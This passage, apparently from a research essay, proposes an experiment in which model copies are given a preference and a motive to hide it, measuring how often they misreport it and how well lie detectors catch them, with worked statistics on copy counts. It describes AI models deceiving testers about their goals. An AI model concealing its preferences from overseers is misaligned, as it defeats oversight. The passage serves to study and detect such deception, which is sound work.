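| Copy has the preference | Gives *a* | Gives *m* and, with detectors, *d* |
| Copy lacks the preference | Gives the rate of false confessions | Gives the detectors' false alarms |

If 18 of 20 copies report their preference when they have no motive to hide it, and 9 do when they have a motive, *a* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.5. Perez and Long's control questions, or predictions by a closely related model, would show how much of *a* an outsider could match.

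The motive to misreport is the hardest part to build. An instruction to keep a secret is a weak motive and may only test obedience. Training a copy to protect its preference is more realistic but might erase the copy's access to that preference, and its ignorance would then look like lying. Researchers could put the motive in a removable adapter and check that the true reports return when they switch the adapter off. They would also have to set the detectors' thresholds without using answers from the copies under test, as a real tester would have to.

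The number of copies matters because the two paths start out identical and separate gradually. With 20 copies of second-generation size, the slow path would produce about 10 warnings and the fast path about 5. A researcher who took 8 or more warnings as a sign of the slow path would be right about 87% of the time. In the funding example, that accuracy is worth roughly 1.0 of the possible 1.5. With 50 copies and a cutoff of 18, the researcher would be right about 97% of the time.

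As with other model organisms, the results might not carry over to goals that a model acquires by accident. Outsiders could run the experiment on open models today, but repeating it on the strongest models would require the kind of persistent, deep access inside AI companies that Apollo asked for in October 2026.
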